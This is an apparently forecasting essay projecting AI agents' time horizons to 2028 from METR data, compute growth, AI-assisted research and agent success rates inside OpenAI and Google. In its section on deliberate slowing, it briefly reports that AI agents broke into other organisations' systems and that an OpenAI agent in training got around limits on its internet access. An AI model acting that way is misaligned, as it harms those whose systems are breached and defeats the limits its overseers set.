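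It's easiest to work in doublings, because errors that multiply the horizon can then be added. In one run, the true starting horizon might be 0.4 doublings above the estimate of 5.33 hours, the first year might bring 2.3 doublings and the second 2.8, and a new task suite might lower the result by 0.3. The sum is 5.2 doublings, which takes the horizon from 5.33 hours to 196. After 10,000 runs, the forecaster sorts the results from lowest to highest. The 1,000th is the 10th percentile, the 5,000th is the median and the 9,000th is the 90th percentile.

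The next table is illustrative. Its inputs are judgments based on the evidence above, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. The middle case is 2.8 doublings a year, and each error follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Each row includes the errors in the rows above it, and the percentiles are horizons in hours for November 2027.

| Error added | Standard deviation (doublings) | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
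|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 0.55 | 160 | 250 | 410 |
| Growth rate | 0.6 per year | 80 | 250 | 820 |
| Change of rate in the second year | 1.0 | 60 | 250 | 1,100 |
| New task suite | 0.6 | 50 | 250 | 1,200 |

The first input is about as wide as METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5. The second puts the doubling time between roughly 100 and 180 days in 80% of runs, which is wider than METR's interval because the rate has varied so much from year to year. The third allows growth to slow down or speed up. A fall from tenfold to threefold annual growth would remove 1.7 doublings a year, and the curve with ever shorter doubling times adds about 1.5. With normal distributions the runs aren't necessary, since the squares of the standard deviations add up and give the same percentiles directly. A simulation is useful when the inputs are lopsided or depend on one another.

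In the full version, the horizon passes one working month in about 63% of runs and one working year in fewer than 5%. The two growth-rate errors account for almost four-fifths of the variance. Measuring the starting horizon perfectly would narrow the 80% range only from 50–1,200 hours to about 60–1,100, so knowing whether growth will speed up or slow down would improve a two-year projection more.

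Drawing the starting horizon and the doubling time independently leaves out the connection between them. The starting model is also the last point in the trend, so an error in its horizon changes the slope of the fitted line. In the seven-model regression from the previous section, halving the horizon of Opus 4.5 lengthens the doubling time from 131 days to about 141. The projection for November 2027 then drops from 250 hours to about 100, whereas the lower starting value alone would reduce it to 127. A more careful simulation would redraw all the measured horizons and refit the line in every run.

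For early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the same inputs give a median of 24 hours. About four-fifths of runs fall below METR's reported estimate of roughly 40 hours. That estimate is well within the illustration's simulated range, but a single outcome can't show whether its ranges are the right width.

### From 2026 to the end of 2028

A new projection should start from the highest horizon that METR measured reasonably well. On TH1.1, that is 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Mythos Preview scored higher, at about 17.4 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that suite. The estimate of about 40 hours for models such as GPT-6 Astra comes from a newer suite with longer tasks and is known only second-hand, so it is better used to check the projection.

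The three rates below are 129 days, METR's later fit to TH1.1; 110 days, the pace The Information reported for the new suite; and 196 days, which represents a return to the long-run average. All results are for 31 December 2028.

| Doubling time (days) | From 12 hours on 5 February 2026 | From 40 hours in early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 | 510 hours (3 working months) | 810 hours (5 months) |
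| 129 | 3,600 hours (21 months) | 3,900 hours (23 months) |
| 110 | 9,500 hours (57 months) | 8,500 hours (51 months) |

The choice of starting model hardly matters at the two faster rates. At 129 days per doubling, Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon would grow to 40 hours by mid-September 2026, within about two weeks of Astra's release. At the same rate, it would reach 167 hours, a working month, in June 2027, which matches Metavert's projection of month-long tasks by mid-2027. METR could next clearly confirm or contradict the trend at that point.

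The projection for the end of 2028 depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's interval of 104 to 158 days around its 129-day estimate gives a range of 1,250 to 14,000 hours, or about seven months to seven years of work. That range accounts only for error in the average past rate, not for error in the starting value, a change in the trend or a change of tasks.

### Beyond the longest tested task

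The longest tasks in TH1.1 take a person about 30 hours, and only 5 of the 228 take 16 hours or more. The January 2026 projection reaches 30 hours in July 2026 at the fast rate, in October 2026 at the middle rate and in March 2027 at the slow rate. The suite has no tasks long enough to test the values projected after those dates. TH2 extends the range, but no published figure comes near 3,600 hours.

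This problem differs from ordinary forecasting error because a time horizon, as Nguyen and Fithian define it, belongs to a specified collection of tasks. The collection for a 10-hour horizon contains tasks shorter and longer than 10 hours. A 3,600-hour horizon would need tasks that take one person well over a year, and nobody has written any, so the number comes entirely from the equation. Two forecasters who project 3,600 and 9,500 hours may not disagree about anything that anyone could currently observe.

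Even the human time becomes hard to define for a 21-month task. METR uses the time taken by a skilled person who is new to the project, but nobody is still new after a few months. Projects of that length also usually involve several people, while METR's tasks have to be self-contained and not split into independent parts, so it isn't clear how many 21-month tasks would qualify. Timing them would be close to impossible. If three people attempted each of 20 tasks, at 3,600 hours per attempt, the total would be 216,000 hours, or 108 years of full-time work.

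A projection of 3,600 hours summarizes what eight more doublings at the recent pace would produce. It doesn't show that a model will be able to run a two-year project, which might require skills that a 30-hour task doesn't, such as noticing after six months that the original plan was wrong. Scores on shorter tasks can't show whether a model has those skills, so a forecaster who wants a testable claim should stop the projection at tasks of a few weeks.

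## Checking whether the causes of the trend will last

Most of the uncertainty in a two-year projection comes from the growth rate, so a forecaster needs some idea of what drives it. Growth has come from more training compute, better methods and, increasingly, the use of AI in AI research. Each of these could reach a limit, and companies or governments could also decide to slow development.

### Training compute

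Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers achieved this by buying more chips, using better ones and running them for longer, all of which costs money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). This spending covers far more than training, since the same data centres also serve customers. If it kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach almost $2.3 trillion in 2028.

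AI revenue has grown fast enough to make further increases plausible. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the frontier companies' revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold for the part of 2026 he covers. Part of that acceleration comes from combining companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth does. Two more years at tenfold would multiply Anthropic's revenue by 100, so that rate is a poor basis for projecting compute to the end of 2028.

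Electricity could become a limit before money does. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts in September, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the computing power of the largest site had to grow fivefold a year, and its chips did 1.5 times as much work per watt each year, the site would need 3.3 times as much electricity each year, reaching more than 10 gigawatts after two years. Companies can spread a training run over several sites or let it run longer, but power plants and grid connections take years to build.

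Memory chips are a similar problem. Each AI processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the model's parameters and feed them to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of this memory, and a new factory takes years to build. A shortage would probably raise prices and delay deliveries, so compute growth would more likely slow than stop.

### What slower compute growth would do to horizons

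Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model for this case. They assume that a time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by a factor *A* for the efficiency of the algorithms. The growth rates then combine as

growth of horizon = *γ* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

These are logarithmic rates, so halving a growth rate of fivefold a year gives 2.2-fold. *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it at about 0.45 using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They chose these because the models in each family differ in size but share training methods. At that value, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and a year of fivefold growth adds only about one doubling. METR's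 doubling time of 131 days means 2.8 doublings a year, so most of the growth has to come from *A*.

But better algorithms also need compute, because researchers find them by running experiments. In the model, the growth rate of *A* ends up proportional to that of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth rate therefore halves the growth rate of horizons.

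Whitfill and colleagues projected AI progress using OpenAI's own spending forecast, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, models can do one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than if the past trend continued. The delay is longer for long tasks and high reliability because models reach those milestones later, after more years of slower compute growth.

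The dates are already outdated because they assume the old seven-month doubling time, but the proportional rule can still be applied to a faster trend. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubling every 129 days, the projection for the end of 2028 is about 3,600 hours. If compute growth halved in January 2028, the projection would fall to about 1,300 hours, and if it halved in January 2027, to about 500. A slowdown that begins in January 2028 would set progress back by half a year by the end of that year. Most of the lost progress would come later, so the slowdown matters less for a two-year forecast than for a ten-year one.

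Compute and horizons both grew steadily from 2018 to 2025, so the historical record would look the same if the link between them were weaker. The test on Llama and Qwen models is better evidence for the link, but it covers only two families, and horizons levelled off somewhat among the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues accounted for this levelling off, the projected delay in reaching one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

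The model also errs in the other direction because it treats compute as the only input to research and leaves out labour. If the model includes human researchers, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI labour is different because a company can multiply it within months. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their compute-only assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research drive rapid progress without much more hardware.

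### Better algorithms

Researchers express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. Published estimates run from about 3 to about 60. Over two years, the low estimate would reduce the compute needed 9-fold and the high estimate 3,600-fold, so the result of a causal forecast depends heavily on which estimate its author picks.

Much of the disagreement is about which gains to count. Low estimates often come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5 from time horizons, which also reflect gains from later stages such as reinforcement learning. Their 95% interval is wide, from roughly 2 to 37.

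Estimates rise further when researchers measure how quickly a small new model catches up with a large old one. Developers often train small models on the output of bigger ones, so part of the compute that appears to have been saved was spent on the bigger model. A catch-up rate is more useful for predicting when a capability will become cheap than for predicting how fast the best models will improve.

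The period also matters. Rearranging the equation above gives the yearly algorithmic gain that each of METR's doubling times would require if training compute grows fivefold a year and *γ* is 0.454.

| Doubling time (days) | Models METR fitted | Required algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 | 2019 to 2025 | 3.4-fold |
| 131 | Since 2023 | 14-fold |
| 89 | Since 2024 | 105-fold |

Those gains were not observed directly but are the remainder after subtracting the effect of training compute, so they include better data, better scaffolds, more reinforcement learning and any error in *γ*. A hundredfold improvement each year seems unlikely to last indefinitely, which is another reason to distrust the 89-day doubling time for long projections. If the remainder fell from 14-fold to 3.5-fold a year, horizons would go back to doubling about every 195 days.

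### The gain from reinforcement learning

One plausible reason for such a fall is that developers have been scaling up reinforcement learning from almost nothing. A company might spend 1 of its 100 units of training compute on reinforcement learning, then a year later spend half of 500 units on it. Its reinforcement learning compute would have grown 250-fold while its total grew fivefold. Because the share would already be half, reinforcement learning compute could grow little faster than the total from then on.

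Epoch AI dates the 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October of that year. It links both accelerations to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, and the timing roughly fits. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so either the April date is imprecise or something else caused part of the acceleration in Epoch's index.

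If the gain were only a single jump, the trend should have returned to its old slope afterwards. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and found both a jump and a trend two to three times as steep among the reasoning models. But a scale-up that takes two or three years would also produce a steep line while it lasted. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the data up to then couldn't show whether the faster growth would last.

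The 2026 results are some evidence that the gain will not end quickly. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 barely changed when METR added the models of early 2026, and the reported figure for its new task suite is even shorter. Reinforcement learning may still have room to grow, or another cause may have replaced it as its effect shrank. In the pessimistic case, where the doubling time returns to 196 days in January 2027, the projection for the end of 2028 falls from 3,600 hours to about 930.

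### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence that another cause has taken over comes from inside Anthropic. METR examined the company's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether capabilities were growing faster and how much of any speed-up came from AI. It published its findings on 5 November.

According to the parts of the report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Because of the data on unreleased models, METR had a much more recent view of progress than outsiders have.

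METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It based this judgment on the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and on other evidence.

Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called that number very uncertain. The percentage applies to the increase in speed, so if Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the added 1, and without AI's help Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace. On this reading, AI speeds up the development of better AI by a factor of about 1.7 (2 / 1.2), which is called AI R&D acceleration. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, before AI's contribution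 grew.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. It also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was much less sure of this because its view had changed several times as it received more information. Readers can't check the reasoning about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted that analysis.

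Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the key evidence. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

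METR doesn't accept payment for this kind of work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to the news agency AP. Its staff disagreed about the evidence and hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, thezvi notes, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A result that goes against its investigators' expectations deserves a little more trust, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence.

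### How much faster AI makes the researchers

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR does. According to The Indian Express, users of the best internal model said in informal polls in October that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company.

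Even honest answers could be consistent with a much smaller overall effect. If AI makes someone 12 times as fast at 55% of a job and no faster at the rest, the whole job goes about twice as fast. The remainder might be deciding what to try or waiting for a training run to finish.

In a May review of the research section of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's surveys for their sample size, coarse questions and framing. It had found in earlier work that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview multiplied output by four, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower.

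In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. In a common textbook model, output is proportional to code raised to the power of coding's share of the work, so if that share is one third, eight times as much code doubles output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, whose conclusion requires the new code to be as good and as concise as the old.

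An outside estimate from spring 2026 is lower. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a few months later at OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimate predates Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, so it doesn't contradict a larger effect in October.

AI agents working alone have done much worse. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%, which would have cost about $3,750 in human work. GPT-5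 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

The contest was a hard test because the easy improvements had already been made and it included none of Anthropic's unreleased models. It also didn't test the main way Anthropic uses AI, which is to assist people who choose what to work on. It is therefore weak evidence against the twofold speed-up, and better evidence that the speed-up still depends on human researchers.

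### Spending and catching up

Imas and Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's speed-up to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Their analysis conflicts less with METR's finding on compute than it seems to, because METR ruled out an acceleration only in *training* compute. A company can also spend more on experiments, staff, data and running its agents, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model, better algorithms come from experimental compute. METR had data on several of these inputs, but most of the key evidence is gone, so outsiders can't see how METR separated the effects of these inputs from those of AI.

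The two explanations, spending and AI research labour, can also overlap, because money spent on running AI agents buys that labour. The useful question for a forecaster is whether progress would keep accelerating if budgets grew only at their old rate, but published evidence doesn't show whether it would.

METR noted that a slow start could also have inflated the result. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals have already proved. The best public model's score on Epoch's index rose from 154.7 in December 2025 to 166 in September 2026, or about 15 points a year, close to the rate of 14 points a year since late 2024. If Anthropic doubled its pace while the public frontier's pace hardly changed, some of the speedup may have come from catching up.

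However, catching up should stop once a company is in front. Anthropic's unreleased models are apparently better than anything the public has seen, and the estimated speed-up got larger when METR included them. So catching up probably explains the early part of the acceleration better than the latest part. If the index keeps climbing at the new rate through 2027, this explanation will be hard to defend at all.

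### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Even if METR is right that AI now makes AI research substantially faster, progress could settle at a higher constant rate instead of accelerating without end. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the loops through which better AI leads to still better AI. Whether these loops keep accelerating progress depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another.

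In a hypothetical feedback loop, a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in research output improves AI by 0.8%. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.8 gives 0.4, so each round of improvement is 0.4 times the size of the one before. An initial improvement of 10% leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total of about 17%. The loop amplifies the initial improvement, but the additional gains shrink toward zero. If the product were above 1, each round would be bigger than the last.

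Applying the same arithmetic to METR's estimate gives a rough value for the loop's product. If the pace would be 1.2 times the old one without AI's help and is actually 2 times, a product of 0.4 is enough to explain the difference. Keeping the 80% share but using METR's lower and upper figures of 1.3 and 3 gives products of about 0.2 and 0.5. All three are well below 1, so a company can double its pace with AI's help and still need more chips and people to keep that pace up.

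Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a rough calibration. They find that the loops aren't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but appear to be getting stronger. The product should rise above 0.4 as AI takes over more of the work that is now delayed waiting for people, but it could fall if good ideas get harder to find or experiments have to wait for chips.

They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might become much better at raising scores on AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other economically valuable work. METR's result could be an example, because it applies to well-specified tasks and the company's index favours work that is easy to check. A forecaster should be more cautious about applying the twofold speed-up to legal advice or management than to programming.

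If the speed-up spread to time horizons, it would change the projection a lot. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubling every 129 days, the horizon reaches about 70 hours by the end of 2026 and 500 by the end of 2027. If the growth rate doubled in January 2027, the end-of-2027 horizon would be about 3,500 hours. That case is aggressive, because the 129-day trend already matches the reported horizon for GPT-6 Astra to within about two weeks, and METR measured the speed-up at only one company. It belongs in the upper part of a forecaster's range, and the case where the reinforcement-learning gain ends belongs in the lower part.

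### Deliberate slowing

In 2026 companies also slowed parts of their own work after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August its reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

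OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. It announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A pause that broad affects two causes of progress, the training itself and the help researchers get from the strongest agents.

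A short pause makes little difference to a two-year forecast. At 129 days per doubling, two weeks without progress leaves the horizon about 7% lower than otherwise, and three months leaves it 39% lower. Even a 39% drop is well within the error on a single measured horizon. A company can also recover some of the lost time if its researchers keep working on methods while the training runs are stopped. A lasting agreement to halve the growth rate would matter far more, with the same effect as the halving of compute growth described earlier.

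Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something like that on 12 September, when he urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", AP reports. Anthropic had already argued in June that the world should have the option of a pause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

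The measured record since then shows little sign of a slowdown. Anthropic finished training another unreleased model in September or October, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to October, after Amodei's essay. By late 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, despite its September pause and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1. Anthropic was also preparing a public share offering that AP said could be the largest ever, which gives the company a strong reason to keep improving its products.

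Companies can hold back releases without slowing research, so a drop in public models wouldn't by itself mean that capabilities had stopped growing. According to McCandlish's summary of the study, METR thinks development could speed up further by default. A forecaster should allow some chance of an enforced slowdown before the end of 2028, perhaps after a worse incident, but the events of 2026 give no reason to assume one in the middle case.

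## From test results to autonomy in real work

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, which means it would fail about half of all 12-hour tasks, even tasks as tidy as METR's. The figure doesn't show that it can do 12 hours of unsupervised work. Work inside a company is messier, and the people who do it know it much better than METR's testers knew their tasks. Forecasters therefore have to discount the projected horizon heavily when they project autonomy. In 2026 OpenAI and Google published enough about their own agents to give a rough idea of how large the discount should be.

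### Success rates above 50%

METR also estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Opus 4.6 that is about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's copy of METR's data. Opus 4.6 is therefore suited to tasks of about an hour if one failure in five is acceptable.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple account of how reliability falls with length in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then decays the way a radioactive substance does. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

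*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The formula gives a model a 50% chance of success on a task as long as its 50% horizon, and a 25% chance on one twice as long. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *t* = 0.32 × *h*, so the 80% horizon should always be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, more than three times METR's figure.

It also predicts too much for other models. The values for o3 and GPT-5 below come from METR's first task suite, as tdo reported them in August 2025, and the rest come from TH1.1. All horizons are in minutes.

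| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's formula | METR's 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon divided by its 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 | 30 | 20 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 25 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 294 | 95 | 49 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 720 | 232 | 70 | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1,044 | 336 | 186 | 0.18 |

The likely reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an agent. Suppose its success rate halves with every 2 hours of task length on half of all tasks, and with every 50 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate then falls to 80% at 1.4 hours and to 50% at 6.9 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.2, even though Ord's formula holds exactly within each half. The hard tasks produce failures even at short lengths, which lowers the 80% horizon, while the easy ones keep the overall success rate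 up at long lengths.

METR's suite mixes tasks of similar length that differ in how hard they are for a model. GPT-5 always passed a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. Ord's ratio should work better for a long job made up of many similar steps, such as converting hundreds of files one after another, because each step carries about the same risk of failure.

The unusually low ratio for Opus 4.6 may be partly due to an error in its 50% horizon. If its ratio were the same as GPT-5's, an 80% horizon of 70 minutes would correspond to a 50% horizon of 6.4 hours, which is within METR's interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

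The choice of curve matters even more at higher required success rates. The next table starts from the 12-hour horizon and compares Ord's formula with METR's logistic curve, whose slope is inferred from METR's 50% and 80% horizons.

| Required success rate | Ord's formula | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes |
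| 95% | 53 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds |

Nobody has measured the values in the last row. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and short tasks are hard to design and to time people on. A few faulty tasks would also ruin the estimate. If the scoring program rejected correct work on 2 tasks in 100, a perfect model would never reach 99%. A forecaster can use the measured 80% values with some confidence, but a claim about 99% reliability depends almost entirely on the assumed curve.

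### The objection to a 50% bar

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to the attention that 50% horizons receive. He wrote the piece in May 2026, when METR's estimate for Mythos Preview alarmed many people online. He argues that reliability has always been the main problem with generative AI, and that a chart requiring only 50% success doesn't address it. Some commentators had said that Mythos Preview "broke" the chart because METR had run out of hard enough tasks. Marcus replies that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if one requires 80% or 95% success.

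An 80% horizon of 3.1 hours is well within the range of METR's task lengths, while a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours is near the upper limit. It therefore makes sense to project the 80% values directly when forecasting autonomy in 2027 or 2028.

His objection has less force against the growth rate. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew 3.6-fold and the 80% horizon 3.8-fold. METR finds very similar trends at both success rates over the longer record and expects the same at higher ones. Marcus correctly answers that there is no data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising. But a higher required success rate alone is no reason to expect slower growth.

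*The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, raises a deeper objection, that combining task length with a success rate gives an arbitrary number. How long a person takes to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length. Marcus and Davis thought one could put together two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. Its horizon would then be 30 seconds or 20 minutes, depending on which set was used. The steady rise in horizons on METR's own tasks is evidence that they measure something real, but the example is a good reason to test a horizon on a different kind of work before applying it there.

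Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to check the results. Without checking, half the finished work would be wrong, and nobody would know which half. Suppose a person needs 12 hours for a task, an agent succeeds half the time, and checking its result takes an hour. The person spends one hour checking and, half the time, 12 more doing the task, which averages 7 hours instead of 12. If checking takes 7 hours, the average is 13 and using the agent wastes time. In general, the agent saves time if checking takes less than *p* × *t*, where *p* is the success rate and *t* is the time the task would take a person.

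### Research tasks inside OpenAI

The most detailed record of agents in real work comes from OpenAI, which published data about its own researchers in September and November 2026. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system seems to need a lot of direction, since the same report shows that over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks of four to eight hours.

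OpenAI used an AI agent to classify tasks as successes or failures, and counted only those whose actual outcome the agent could determine. It also dropped any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks.

These rules probably favour work with a clear result. It's easy to check whether a program ran or a training job started, but hard to judge whether an agent gave good advice about which experiment to try. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, so we can't learn much from the success rates about how well they plan.

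In November OpenAI reported how often agents finished tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The two reports don't form a single series, because OpenAI changed its method between them.

The type of work made a large difference. Two of the rates below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and the others come from OpenAI's own summary.

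| Type of task | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models for users | 25% |

Broader categories follow the same pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. Infrastructure work is the closest of the three to METR's programming tasks but has the lowest rate, so agents may not do best at work that resembles the tests.

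According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. For example, if half of a team's requests were for monitoring and half for writing the code that runs models, the rates in the table would give an average of 52%. If monitoring rose to 70% of requests, the average would rise to 63% even if the agents had not improved.

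OpenAI's figures also allow a rough estimate of time horizons. A METR-style curve fitted through the success rates at the midpoint of each bracket (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles about every five months, only a little slower than METR's trend. But the 80% horizon on the same curves hardly grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October.

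Both can be true because agents improved most on the longest tasks. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold for tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold for tasks of four to eight hours. The 80% values are much weaker evidence than the 50% values because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either bracket. Even so, they suggest that agents increasingly succeed at longer work but still fail at a fair share of simple requests.

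Researchers still valued the agents highly. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to getting help from a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. In interviews, some researchers complained that agents lacked research judgment and produced "AI slop" that someone had to review closely before using it at scale. An agent that is unreliable on its own can still be very useful to a researcher who can catch its mistakes.

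### Google's chart and Naam's comparison

Google published a similar chart of agents' success by task length when it released its Gemini Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show growth. Naam worked out from it that agents at Google reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI was 16 minutes.

His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own data would give, because he tried not to penalize the models for ambiguous or impossible tasks and broken tools. He says these adjustments don't change his conclusions much. The simpler calculation from two of OpenAI's brackets also gives 16 minutes, but this is only partly reassuring because it doesn't make these adjustments and uses less data.

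For the comparison, Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style 80% horizons. His ratios of 33 and 41 imply converted values of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. The OpenAI value is 22% of the roughly 40-hour 50% horizon METR reported for models such as GPT-6 Astra, which is similar to the ratios METR has measured for other models. So the conversion looks reasonable, at least for OpenAI, and doesn't explain the gap.

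A difference in units could explain much of the gap. METR's human times are for skilled people new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the work well can be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on its own researchers, who know the code they work on, an 8.8-hour task on METR's scale could be as little as a 53-minute task on OpenAI's. That would leave a 3.3-fold gap at OpenAI and a 4.1-fold gap at Google.

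At 129 days per doubling, a 33-fold gap takes about 21 months to close, while a 3.3-fold gap takes about 7. Which gap is right depends on whose time OpenAI's estimates represent, and OpenAI's September description of them as the time "a human" would take doesn't settle that. Tenfold is also the largest correction in the range, and a threefold correction would leave an 11-fold gap.

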